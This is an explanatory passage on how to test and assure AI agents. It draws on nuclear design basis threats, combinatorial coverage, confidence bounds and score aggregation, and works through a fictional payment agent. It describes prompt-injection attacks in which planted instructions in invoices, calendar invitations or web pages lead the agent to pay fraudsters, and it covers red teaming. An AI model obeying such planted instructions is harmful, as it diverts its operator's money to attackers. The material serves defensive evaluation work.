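A continuous range contains infinitely many values, so testers have to choose. They can divide the range into classes within which the system should behave the same way, and test one value from each. They can also test on either side of a boundary. Since the payment agent may pay up to €5,000 without asking, a tester would try €5,000 and €5,001 as well as an ordinary bill for €800. Testers can also draw values at random according to how often they occur in practice, which represents normal use fairly but makes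 most of the tests easy cases. Menzel and colleagues acknowledge that systematic selection of this kind doesn't show how much coverage is enough.

*Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes the reverse process, in which analysts record a drive on a real motorway, pick out concrete scenarios and match each to a logical one. If a concrete scenario matches none of the existing logical scenarios, the analysts can add a new one to their list.

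People have used the three terms loosely. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen et al., 2025) points out that the original definition leaves it unclear whether a concrete scenario fixes only the starting conditions or everything that follows. It gives the example of a road user who starts at position (−50, 100) and moves at a constant velocity of (10, −5). After *t* seconds the road user is at (−50 + 10*t*, 100 − 5*t*), so after 20 seconds they are at (150, 0). If the tester fixes this whole path, the road user will reach (150, 0) even if the car under test pulls out in front, whereas they may brake if the tester fixes only the start and lets a model of a driver take over.

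Testers of AI agents also choose between a fixed script and an interactive test. The payment agent might email the supposed supplier to ask whether the new bank details are genuine. Nobody answers in a test with a fixed script, but in an interactive test the fraudster replies with a convincing explanation, which makes the agent's decision harder. A report that the agent "passed the invoice scenario" could refer to either test, so the scenario should state which parties can react and how.

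Neurohr and colleagues also describe a newer, fourth level, the abstract scenario, which lies between functional and logical. The writer states constraints in formal logic, such as that one vehicle must at some point cut in ahead of another, and software searches for sequences of events that satisfy them. This approach suits busy city streets, where listing a range for every variable becomes unmanageable. It also keeps the relations between variables, which the original definition of a logical scenario allowed for but the industry's standard format for logical scenarios left out. Without these relations, random sampling can produce impossible scenarios, such as an overtaking car that is slower than the car it overtakes.

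### Where scenarios come from

Incident records are the most convincing source because nobody can dismiss an event that has already happened as far-fetched. But they cover only past events, and they are incomplete. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) note in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that crash databases miss some kinds of collision and contain little detail about the moments before impact, so Waymo adds its own road data and expert analysis. Records of attacks on AI agents are even more limited because the agents are new.

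Intelligence on adversaries can cover people who have not attacked yet. It is often uncertain, so the IAEA wants the agencies that supply it to state their confidence in each item. The IAEA also advises caution before ruling out a highly capable group only because it seems to have no motive, since the evidence about motives may be poor. Much of this intelligence is secret, and the people who write tests for a commercial product may never see it.

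Experts at a workshop can think of threats that have no precedent and that no intelligence source has reported. The scenarios they produce depend on who attends. A group of security engineers may describe the planted instructions in detail but overlook the accounts clerk who approves every request without checking it.

Field data from a system in use or on trial are the best basis for setting the ranges in a logical scenario, because they show what users and surroundings are like. However, collecting them requires running the system, and a short trial will probably include no serious attack.

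Software can also generate scenarios. In *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, Tuan and Sanyal (2026) derive scenarios from regulations, so that a rule about transactions of $10,000 yields tests just above and just below that amount. This method takes little effort and covers its source material thoroughly, but it will tend to miss dangers that no regulator has written about. If a language model writes the tests, it may also overlook the same problems as the model being tested.

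The sources are most useful together. Incidents and intelligence help establish who the attacker is, workshops add hazards that have not yet occurred, field data supply realistic values, and software can then generate many variations. Someone still has to decide which attackers the system must withstand and which are someone else's responsibility. The nuclear industry has a formal procedure for that decision.

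### The design basis threat

A design basis threat (DBT) is an agreed description of the attackers that a nuclear site's defences must withstand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has included DBTs in its regulations since 1979. A DBT describes the attackers before any attacks are specified. The IAEA's model DBT is a form with one column for armed attackers and another for unarmed ones. Officials fill in the attackers' number, funding and tools, whether they are willing to kill or to die, whether an insider is helping them and whether they can tamper with the supply chain.

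The IAEA sets out five steps for writing a DBT, starting from a national assessment of threats:

1. Officials screen out groups that lack the ability to cause unacceptable harm, or that have neither the motive nor the intention. They must not exclude a group because existing defences would stop it. If they did, the DBT would no longer mention the capability that a particular fence protects against, and the operator could later take the fence down.
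2. They sort the remaining groups into types and write a credible description of each.
3. They adjust the descriptions for policy. Caution about poor intelligence usually makes the assumed attacker stronger, while concern about costs may make the attacker weaker.
4. They tailor the result to the site, taking account of its location, layout and any local threats.
5. They consult the other bodies affected, and one named authority makes the final decision.

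The third step means that a DBT is partly a decision about how much protection to pay for, so an attacker left out of it may still exist. Above a certain level of attacker capability, the state is mainly responsible for protection, since a power station's guards can't be expected to defeat an army. The IAEA wants the state to plan for these stronger attackers, with the operator assisting.

The operator and the regulator then turn the DBT into attack scenarios. Each scenario specifies the attackers' route, how long each barrier delays them and how likely each sensor is to detect them. In the payment example, the rows on the adversary, resources and access are a small DBT, and the course of events is one of many attack scenarios the same fraudster could attempt.

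The NRC tests the defences of every US nuclear power plant with a mock assault once every three years, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, which describes the programme as of July 2024. Inspectors study the plant's security plan, earlier inspection reports and the results of table-top drills, then design a commando-style attack to probe the weaknesses they find. The defenders must keep the attackers from destroying or damaging key equipment. Members of the US special operations forces help the inspectors write the scenarios, and they also assess how well the mock attackers perform.

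The NRC learned that the quality of the mock attackers matters. Before September 2001, plant operators supplied the attackers, often guards from their own site or another company's, or members of police tactical teams, and the results were inconsistent. The NRC now requires a mock force that is trained to its standards and kept separate from the guards it attacks. An AI developer that uses its own staff as attackers has the same conflict of interest that the NRC set out to remove.

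A design basis threat (DBT) for an AI system would need entries that the nuclear version lacks, such as how many attempts the attacker can make and whether the attacker can practise on a copy of the system. A gang that storms a power station needs weapons, gets one attempt and may die, whereas someone who attacks a payment agent can send a thousand invoices remotely, adjust the wording after each failure and sell the version that works.

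### How many combinations can a test set cover?

Once testers have specified an attacker and a logical scenario, they must decide which combinations of values to run. Suppose the testers of the payment agent vary six factors: the file format, the position of the planted text, the authority it claims, its language, the amount and the length of the queue. With five values for each factor, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. At two minutes per test, running each combination once would take about three weeks of nonstop testing. Adding a seventh factor with five values would increase that to more than three months.

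Combinatorial testing reduces the number of tests by covering every small group of values instead of every complete combination. For example, an invoice might vary on three yes-or-no factors: whether it is scanned, whether it is marked urgent and whether it is in a foreign language. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair of values. The first invoice has none of the three features, the second is scanned and urgent, the third is scanned and foreign, and the fourth is urgent and foreign. For any two factors, all four combinations of yes and no appear. But an agent that fails only when an invoice has all three features would pass every test.

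The same reasoning applies to the larger set, which has six factors with five values each. Any two factors have 25 combinations of values, and each test covers only one of them, so covering every pair takes at least 25 tests. Neil Sloane's *A library of over 200 orthogonal arrays* lists an arrangement that covers every pair in exactly 25 runs, so pairwise testing reduces the number of tests from 15,625 to 25.

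Those 25 pairwise tests miss most three-way combinations. There are 20 ways to choose three factors from six, and each choice has 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of values, for a total of 2,500. Each test includes 20 of them, so 25 tests cover at most 500, or 20 per cent. If the agent fails only on one particular combination of three values, the tests have at best a one-in-five chance of including it. Covering every three-way combination would take at least 125 tests, and covering every four-way combination would take at least 625.

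How much pairwise testing misses depends on how many factors a typical failure involves. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that in NIST studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. According to LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing*, a single value, such as an overlong file name, caused about 40 per cent of one web server's failures, and pairs caused another 30 per cent. Pairwise testing could therefore have missed up to 30 per cent of the server's failures. Combinations of up to three factors accounted for almost 90 per cent. None of the failures studied needed seven factors, so NIST recommends covering all four-way to six-way combinations, though it acknowledges that even this may not find every defect.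 For a system with only six factors of five values each, six-way coverage means running all 15,625 possible tests.

These findings come from conventional software, in which a fault that depends on two values will normally appear whenever both are present. A language model may handle the same invoice correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so one successful run does not show that a combination is free of faults. Its behaviour may also depend on the exact wording of the planted text, which can vary in far more than five ways. Combinatorial testing is still a good way to spread a limited number of tests, but there is little reason to expect NIST's percentages to hold for AI agents.

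Coverage figures also include only the factors that testers have thought of. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers at a Vietnamese bank while running in "shadow mode", alongside the normal process. It handled 27 cases correctly but failed to match two names on a United Nations sanctions list, because a conversion rule had dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test plan without a factor for accents could have reached 100 per cent coverage and found the fault only by chance.

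### Opponents who adapt

An intelligent opponent will look for factors missing from the scenarios, whereas an accident would involve one only by chance. If the payment agent learns to ignore instructions in invoices, a fraudster can put them in a calendar invitation or a supplier's web page. A fixed list of scenarios still covers only invoices, so the agent's score stays high while its security declines. Developers can cause a similar problem unintentionally by training a system on a published list until it handles those cases and little else.

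One response is to update the list. The IAEA suggests reviewing threat assessments and DBTs every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if an attack anywhere changes the threat. It also suggests preparing extra security measures that operators can activate when a new threat appears and there is no time for a full review. After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC required plants to defend against a tougher DBT. It revised the rule again in 2007, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, plants must now assume that attackers may come in several teams and from several directions. Descriptions can still become outdated despite regular reviews. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, once wrote to the NRC's chairman to complain that two documents central to protecting plants from terrorists were out of date.

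Testers who refresh the list of scenarios can't compare a score of 95 per cent on this year's list with the same score on last year's. To measure progress, they can keep some scenarios unchanged and replace the rest, as long as they report the scores for the two groups separately.

In open-ended red teaming, a group plays the adversary with a goal and a set of limits but no script. Its members can change their approach as they see how the system responds, much as the NRC's inspectors design each assault around the particular plant. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing among its methods. A successful attack is strong evidence of a weakness, but a failed one is harder to interpret because the system may be secure or the team may have been inexperienced, short of time or unlucky. Different teams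 will also try different things, so their results are a poor basis for ranking systems. Testers can recover some consistency by adding each successful attack to the fixed list of scenarios.

Keeping the test attacks secret helps prevent developers from rehearsing for them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps the details of its mock assaults on nuclear plants secret but warns operators that one is coming, partly for safety and partly because the plant needs a second set of guards to provide real security during the exercise. A developer could likewise know the date of a test and the description of the attacker without seeing the attacks. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tests were demanding. A developer that hosts the model on its own servers may also be able to read the test inputs in its logs, so evaluators need new attacks for each round. Even hidden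 tests cover only a limited list of attacks, and a real fraudster can try others.

None of these replies deals fully with a hazard that nobody has imagined. Red teams are good at finding what a determined person could do, but they may miss faults that involve no adversary, such as the Vietnamese bank's missing accents. Broad simulation and trials in real conditions have a better chance of exposing such faults. Waymo, for example, relies on methods other than its collision scenarios to look for unknown hazards. Testers can't estimate from a list of scenarios how much it leaves out.

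For deliberate attacks, the most defensible approach, which the nuclear industry uses, is to agree on the kind of attacker to defend against and leave the choice of attacks open. Evaluators can then report a result narrow enough to be true, such as that three experienced testers with 40 hours and no inside access failed to divert a payment. No list of scenarios can support the much broader claim that the agent is secure against prompt injection.

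## What can test events show, and how many are needed?

Suppose the payment agent rejects every false invoice that testers send it. Whether the company should trust it with real money depends on how closely the tests resembled real use and how many separate tests there were.

### Simulation, closed sites and field trials

In a simulation, testers run the software against a computer model of its surroundings. They can repeat dangerous events thousands of times at little cost, but the results don't account for anything the model omits, such as the way real fog scatters light into a camera.

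Testers run the finished product on a closed site they control, such as a test track or a copy of a company's payment system with no real money in it. These tests measure how real sensors, hardware and operators perform, whereas simulations rely on assumptions about them. Each run takes staff and time, so testers can do fewer runs than in simulation, and conditions vary less than in ordinary use.

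A field trial runs the system in its intended setting, usually with a person ready to step in. Testers see real inputs at their real frequency, including some that nobody thought to put in a scenario. But serious events are rare in a short trial, and interventions hide some of the results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a car's safety monitor that brakes. If no collision follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate what would have happened without it, so even a trial on real roads can depend on a model. The paper also shows that records that count failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. The payment agent's log should therefore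 distinguish delaying a genuine bill from paying a fraudster.

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. For these, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends treating the system like a junior doctor. Developers train it in all its skills, but it may use only the least risky one, under supervision. Meanwhile, it records what it would have done with the others. The payment agent could start by paying only bills under €100 and log what it would do with larger ones for staff to check.

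### How many clean runs are enough?

If a system fails on each run with probability *p*, independently of other runs, the chance that it gets through *n* runs without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So 300 clean runs are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, because a worse system would probably have failed at least once.

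The same reasoning gives a limit for any number of clean runs. Testers solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 to find the failure rate *p* at which *n* runs would have only a 5 per cent chance of all being clean. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with formalising this kind of bound in 1983.

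The 95 per cent confidence level means that a system below the required standard has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. This is different from the probability that the tested system is good enough, which also depends on what assessors had reason to believe about it beforehand.

A low limit on failures per run can also allow a high chance of failure over many runs. If the payment agent pays 1 per cent of false invoices, a fraudster who sends 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies limits on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a set number of attempts. It warns that these limits hold only under modelling assumptions that audits do not test.

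The 3/*n* rule assumes that testers draw their runs at random from the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of those conditions. If one in fifty real invoices is handwritten and the testers used only printed ones, 300 runs without a failure are no evidence about the handwritten ones.

Testers must also decide the number of runs in advance and report all of them. Suppose a developer responds to each failure with a repair that makes no difference, then starts a new set of 300 runs. If the true failure rate is 1 per cent, each set has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures, so the chance of at least one such set in twenty is about 63 per cent.

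Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, offer a method for testers who want to check results as they go. After every run, it recalculates an upper limit on the probability that the next run will reveal a type of failure nobody has seen before. The guarantee holds whenever the tester stops. Developers can often fix or plan for a failure they have seen, so this may be the more useful number when deciding whether to stop testing. The method needs independent inputs drawn from the conditions of use, or knowledge of how the test inputs differ from them.

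### When some runs fail

If a system passes 96 of 100 runs, the usual 95 per cent interval for its true pass rate runs from roughly 90 to 99 per cent. The interval leaves out true rates that would give a result at least this high, or at least this low, less than 2.5 per cent of the time. A system with a true rate of 90 per cent, for example, would pass 96 or more runs in about 2 per cent of such tests, and one with a true rate of 99 per cent would pass 96 or fewer about as rarely. If the standard is 95 per cent, this result can't show whether the system meets it. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing method for AI agents, has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases. In its example, 50 trials gave a lower limit of 79 per cent against a threshold of 85 per cent.

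Each failure raises the number of runs required. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing a failure rate below 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence takes 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one does, 105 if two do and 132 if three do. Before they begin, testers should choose how many failures to allow, because extending the test after each failure gives a poor system extra chances to pass.

Small tests also need a suitable formula for the confidence interval. A common textbook formula takes the observed pass rate plus or minus about two standard errors. For 100 passes in 100 attempts, this gives an interval of zero width, as if the system could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas, which rely on the central limit theorem, for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

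How much a clean test record should change an assessor's mind depends on the failure rates being compared. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. This result is about 14 times as likely from a model that gives harmful answers 0.5 per cent of the time as from one that does so 1 per cent of the time. But it is only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05 per cent as at 0.1 per cent, so it barely helps an assessor tell those two rates apart.

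Skilled attackers may need far fewer trials. Suppose a red team could break 90 per cent of unsafe systems but only 10 per cent of safe ones. It would then be nine times as likely to fail against a safe system as against an unsafe one. For the two rarer failure rates, it would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts to provide equally strong evidence. Kaur chose the 90 and 10 per cent figures for illustration, and a real red team would need a track record against both safe and unsafe systems to know its own success rates.

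### Similar tests count for less

Testers often produce many runs from one template, for example by changing only the supplier's name on a false invoice. If the agent resists the first few, it will probably resist the rest, so the fiftieth variant adds little information.

Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if results from the same template are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. They then divide the number of runs by the "design effect", 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template. Suppose testers run 50 variants of each of 100 templates, or 5,000 runs in all, and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7, so the 5,000 runs carry about as much information as 318 independent ones. If none fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.9 per cent, whereas the 3/*n* rule applied to all 5,000 would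 give 0.06 per cent.

More variants of these 100 templates would barely help, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to at most 100/0.3, or about 333, independent runs. Spreading the same 5,000 runs over 1,000 templates, with five variants each, would be equivalent to about 2,270 independent runs.

Real benchmarks can have much higher correlations. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests whether language models can recommend maintenance for industrial equipment, using about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the correlation between results on questions from the same rule averaged about 0.9, so thousands of questions provided only as much information as 127 to 133 independent ones. For a model scoring 75 per cent, accounting for this correlation increased the margin of error from 1.2 percentage points to 7.5. With each rule treated as one observation, none of the four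 closest pairs of leading models differed significantly.

Testers have to estimate the correlation from their results, but they can't do this if every run passes. In that case they need to use a figure from similar tests, and the limit they report will depend on which figure they choose.

Failures can also cluster in time. Difficult inputs may arrive together, or one failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely (Salako and Zhao, 2022, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*). For example, if the payment agent saves a fraudster's bank details as a supplier's, it may misdirect every later payment to that supplier. Resetting the agent between runs makes the results more independent but hides this kind of failure.

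### Failures too rare to test for

Very strict standards require an impractical number of test runs. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this standard would fail about once in 10 billion hours. If engineers tested ten copies at once, they would wait about 114,000 years on average for the first failure. Testing ten thousand copies would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli say budgets rarely allow more than ten.

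They then examined two ways around the problem. The first was to repair each fault as it appeared and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six repairs. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

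The second was to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let them vote on each output. If each version fails once in a million inputs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion inputs. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as showing that a single program is reliable enough. A developer who uses one language model to check another's payments faces the same difficulty, since both may make the same mistake on a deceptive invoice.

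Systems that rarely have to act and that testers can run quickly are an exception. A system that receives one input a month, with each test taking a tenth of a second, would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same standard. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, assumed a constant failure rate and an observer with no earlier beliefs about it. After *t* hours without failure, the observer should give the system only a 50 per cent chance of surviving another *t* hours. A thousand hours without failure therefore provide little assurance about the next million. One solution is to design the software's surroundings so that nobody depends on it being so reliable. UK nuclear guidelines at the time did not let engineers assume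 that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

Some readers took the 1993 paper to mean that tests could never support a claim beyond a fixed limit, such as 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the test equipment and the method of judging each output then became the main sources of doubt. If an automated judge misses half of an agent's failures, a million runs will give a precise estimate of half the true failure rate.

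### Adding an expert's confidence

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian inference can update that "prior" belief with test results, as in the cyber risk networks. Usually, an expert has to assign probabilities to every possible range of failure rates, and few experts can justify so much detail. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a less demanding approach, now called conservative Bayesian inference. The expert makes one limited statement, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with it.

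Suppose an expert is 90 per cent confident that a system meets its developers' goal of at most one failure in 10,000 runs. The standard is looser, allowing one failure in 1,000 runs, but the assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure that the system meets it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove which prior is the most pessimistic when testing produces no failures. It assigns a 90 per cent chance to a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 and a 10 per cent chance to a rate just over one in 1,000. A system with the higher rate misses the standard by so little that testers would find the shortfall hard to detect.

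Suppose there are 100 systems, 90 of the first kind and 10 of the second. After 830 runs each, about 83 of the 90 good systems would still have clean records, as would about 4.4 of the 10 bad ones. Good systems would then make up 83 out of 87.4, or 95 per cent, of those with clean records. An assessor who sees 830 clean runs can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the system meets the standard.

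The same formula gives very different answers for other levels of prior confidence:

| Expert's confidence that the system meets the goal | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The 3/*n* rule, which uses no prior, requires about 3,000 test events. If an expert is already 95 per cent confident before testing, the requirement is met and no tests are needed.

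The main objection to this method is that its conclusion may depend mostly on the prior. Littlewood and Strigini showed this danger in 1993 by asking what an observer would have to believe before testing to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a system had an even chance of surviving a million. In their two examples, the observer had to start by giving it a 46 or nearly 50 per cent chance of doing so, which means the test barely changed the estimate.

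The method's defenders can reply that it states the expert's belief openly, so others can challenge it. Zhao and colleagues want the prior to rest on evidence, such as how many similar systems turned out to be sound, or the verification of a simple backup that can stop a car safely. The method is also strict when a system fails. In one of their driving examples, after a single fatality, an assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence needed about 16 times as many miles as the classical calculation required. Without further evidence, no number of failure-free runs can support a claim stricter than the developers' original goal.

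These safeguards make the method useful for a system with a well-understood backup or many close predecessors. AI agents are new and change often, so an expert would struggle to justify 90 per cent confidence in one. At 50 per cent, the method requires slightly more testing than the 3/*n* rule. Salako and Zhao found that if runs may be correlated and prior confidence is too low, a long clean record eventually reduces confidence that the system is reliable enough. A long run of successes may mean only that the system has not yet met the conditions in which its failures cluster.

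### A confidence index for AI products

Albertini, Araújo and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness*, propose a simpler way to compare test results with a standard. Stakeholders first set a minimum level of performance. Testers then choose a sample with the same mix of cases as real use, and estimate a 95 per cent interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new samples from the original results, with repeats allowed. To calculate an index, they divide the distance from the average score to the minimum by the distance from the average score to the bottom of the interval. The index is above 1 when the whole interval is above the minimum, and the authors call a system "excellent" when its index is above 2.

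They tried the approach on two commercial systems. One estimated the free space on the cargo decks of oil platforms and had to be right for at least 70 per cent of images. It was right for 35 of 42, or 83 per cent, with an interval from 71 to 93 per cent. Its index was 1.12, so they concluded that the company could consider deploying it, with monitoring. The other system detected credit card fraud and had to catch at least 98 per cent of cases. It caught 8,951 of 9,033, or 99.1 per cent, and its index was 1.98.

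The choice of confidence interval can matter as much as the system's performance. The cargo system succeeded in 35 of 42 cases, for which the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, runs from about 69 to 92 per cent. Its lower end is below the 70 per cent minimum, which would reduce the index to about 0.96 and change the verdict to "unacceptable". For the fraud system, the published interval is nearly three times as wide as 9,033 independent cases would normally give, and a narrower one would have raised the index well above 2. The cargo score could also fall in a foggy season, because the errors occurred in images with shadow, fog on the camera or containers the same colour as the deck.

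The researchers interviewed four AI specialists to find out whether practitioners would use the index. All four strongly agreed that it was useful and that they intended to adopt it. Two of them had led the projects under test and supplied the data, and the researchers presented the approach to each specialist before asking for an opinion. The researchers acknowledge that this may have encouraged agreement and that four people can't represent the field. One specialist doubted that stakeholders could set a minimum for very abstract tasks, and asked what the index adds when a system is clearly good or clearly bad. Another pointed out that a sample matching real use may contain too few cases of rare and changing fraud. The interviews are evidence that some practitioners like the approach, but researchers would have to track systems after deployment to learn whether a higher index predicts fewer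 failures.

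## How are standards and results combined into one verdict?

The confidence index from Albertini and colleagues compares one measure with one minimum. Most systems must meet several standards at once, so evaluators also need a rule for combining the results into one verdict. The same results can lead to approval under one rule and refusal under another.

Suppose testers run the payment agent 1,600 times against four threats, and experts have set a standard for each. The figures are fictional.

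| Threat | Passes | Pass rate | Standard | Lower 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a wrong payment | 498 of 500 | 99.6% | 99% | 98.7% |
| Obeying instructions planted in an invoice | 388 of 400 | 97.0% | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Leaking another supplier's data | 499 of 500 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Failing to hand a doubtful case to a person | 192 of 200 | 96.0% | 95% | 92.9% |

The last column gives the lowest pass rate that each result supports with 95 per cent confidence.

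### Pooled pass rates

The simplest rule is to divide the number of passes by the number of runs. The payment agent passed 1,577 of 1,600 runs, or 98.6 per cent. Under the scheme that Tuan and Sanyal propose for business agents, an agent with a pass rate of at least 95 per cent is approved, one between 80 and 95 per cent needs manual review by an authorised person, and one below 80 per cent cannot go into production. The payment agent would be approved, although it obeyed 3 per cent of the planted instructions and the experts had allowed only 0.5 per cent.

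The agent could have obeyed far more of the planted instructions and still passed. The 95 per cent rule allows 80 failures in 1,600 runs, and the agent failed only 11 runs across the other three threats. It could therefore have obeyed up to 69 of the 400 planted instructions and been approved, or up to 309 and still qualified for manual review.

The pooled rate also depends on how many tests of each kind the testers ran. If the agent had obeyed 100 planted instructions, it would have scored 93.1 per cent and needed review. If its developer then added 800 routine invoices and the agent paid them all correctly, the rate would rise to 95.4 per cent even though the agent had not improved.

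Pooling test results is reasonable when the tests are a fair sample of ordinary work and every failure does about the same harm, as with software that reads dates from invoices. One large sample then gives a more precise estimate than several small ones. Pooling is less suitable when some failures do much more harm than others, as paying a fraudster does compared with handing over a case too late.

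Tuan and Sanyal add some protections by issuing a certificate that covers one version of an agent, expires after a set time, and requires tests for at least 95 per cent of the applicable regulations. Their pilot suggests that this coverage is hard to achieve. They used four methods to generate 1,800 scenarios and checked these against 125 legal requirements in finance, insurance and healthcare. The best method covered 48.3 per cent of the requirements on average. They also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions, and the tests from each method exposed only between 40 and 57 per cent of them, so an agent could pass every test and still have serious faults.

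The pilot tested ways to write scenarios, and the system that would block rejected agents is still a proposed design. There is no evidence yet that thresholds of 95 and 80 per cent separate safe agents from unsafe ones.

### Weighted averages

A weighted average lets experts give more influence to the results that matter most. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, proposes a score of this kind for systems that might treat groups of people unequally:

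DAS = α(1 − FDI) + β(1 − ΔFPR) + γ(1 − ΔFNR) + δ(1 − TSZ)

DAS stands for "Deployment Assurance Score". FDI is how much different measures of fairness disagree about the system. ΔFPR and ΔFNR are the gaps between groups in false positives and false negatives. TSZ is how sharply this disagreement changes when an operator adjusts the system's decision threshold. The four weights, α to δ, add up to 1.

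With equal weights, a system that missed 40 per cent of true matches in one group and none in another would still score 0.90 if the other three quantities were zero. Alsayed applied the framework to facial recognition systems, but assigned the weights by judgement and left other weightings to future work.

Weighting the payment agent's four pass rates differently would not help. They average 98.1 per cent with equal weights, and because each is at least 96 per cent, no weighting could bring the average below 95 per cent.

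A geometric mean penalises weak results more heavily than an ordinary average does. For four scores, it is the fourth root of their product, so scores of 100, 100, 100 and 20 have an ordinary average of 80 but a geometric mean of 67. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* uses this method in its ProofAgent Index, which combines scores for the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and tools, its compliance with rules, and the organisation's control over it. An agent needs a score of 85 to be rated "ready" and 65 to be rated "ready with caveats". The paper's author works for the company behind the product.

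The geometric mean is only slightly lower than the ordinary average unless one score is very low. In the paper's trial, a healthcare agent built on the weakest of three models scored 52 for behaviour and 92 or 93 on everything else. Its ordinary average would have been 82, and its geometric mean was 80. The agent was therefore rated "ready with caveats", but it failed a separate exam. A finance agent built on a better model also scored 80, with 96 for behaviour and lower scores elsewhere, and it passed the exam. For the payment agent, whose pass rates are all close together, the two averages are equal to one decimal place.

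The trial covered twelve configurations: two industries, three models, and either weak or thorough instructions and safeguards. The index used 25 turns of conversation with each configuration, and the exam used ten turns with different traps. Four configurations passed the exam and eight failed. The paper reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.98, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failing configuration has a lower index than a randomly chosen passing one, with a tie counting as half. Of the 32 such pairs, the index ranked 31 correctly and tied on one.

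The paper argues that the index predicts failure better than behaviour alone, for which it reports an AUC of 0.80, but its own results table contradicts this. All eight configurations that failed had behaviour scores of about 52 or less, and all four that passed scored 96 or more, so behaviour alone separates the two groups perfectly. On these figures, adding the other three scores made the prediction slightly worse. Good governance may still matter, but a ten-turn exam of an agent's behaviour can't show whether its owner would notice a mistake or could reverse it.

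### The lowest score

Some designers let the weakest result decide instead of averaging. The classifier from Vasquez and colleagues, which rates written descriptions of AI projects, works this way. One language model assigns a level from 1 to 9 according to the most realistic setting in which the project has worked. Six others each look for a stated weakness in one area, such as data quality or the legal right to use the data. A weakness caps the level at 6 or 4, depending on its severity, and a system in a regulated field can't go above 7 unless the description says it is certified. The result is the lowest of these numbers. A final model reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

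One of the projects, a graduate thesis on detecting tomatoes, earned level 5 for its evidence. The model checking data quality then found a sentence stating that the validation images were unevenly divided between categories, so the thesis dropped to level 4. A single model applying the whole scale in one pass missed that sentence and left the thesis at level 5.

Vasquez and colleagues tried the classifier on ten theses from one institution. The panel gave two of them a lower level than the single model did and none a higher level. No experts had rated the theses, so the trial can't show which levels were right.

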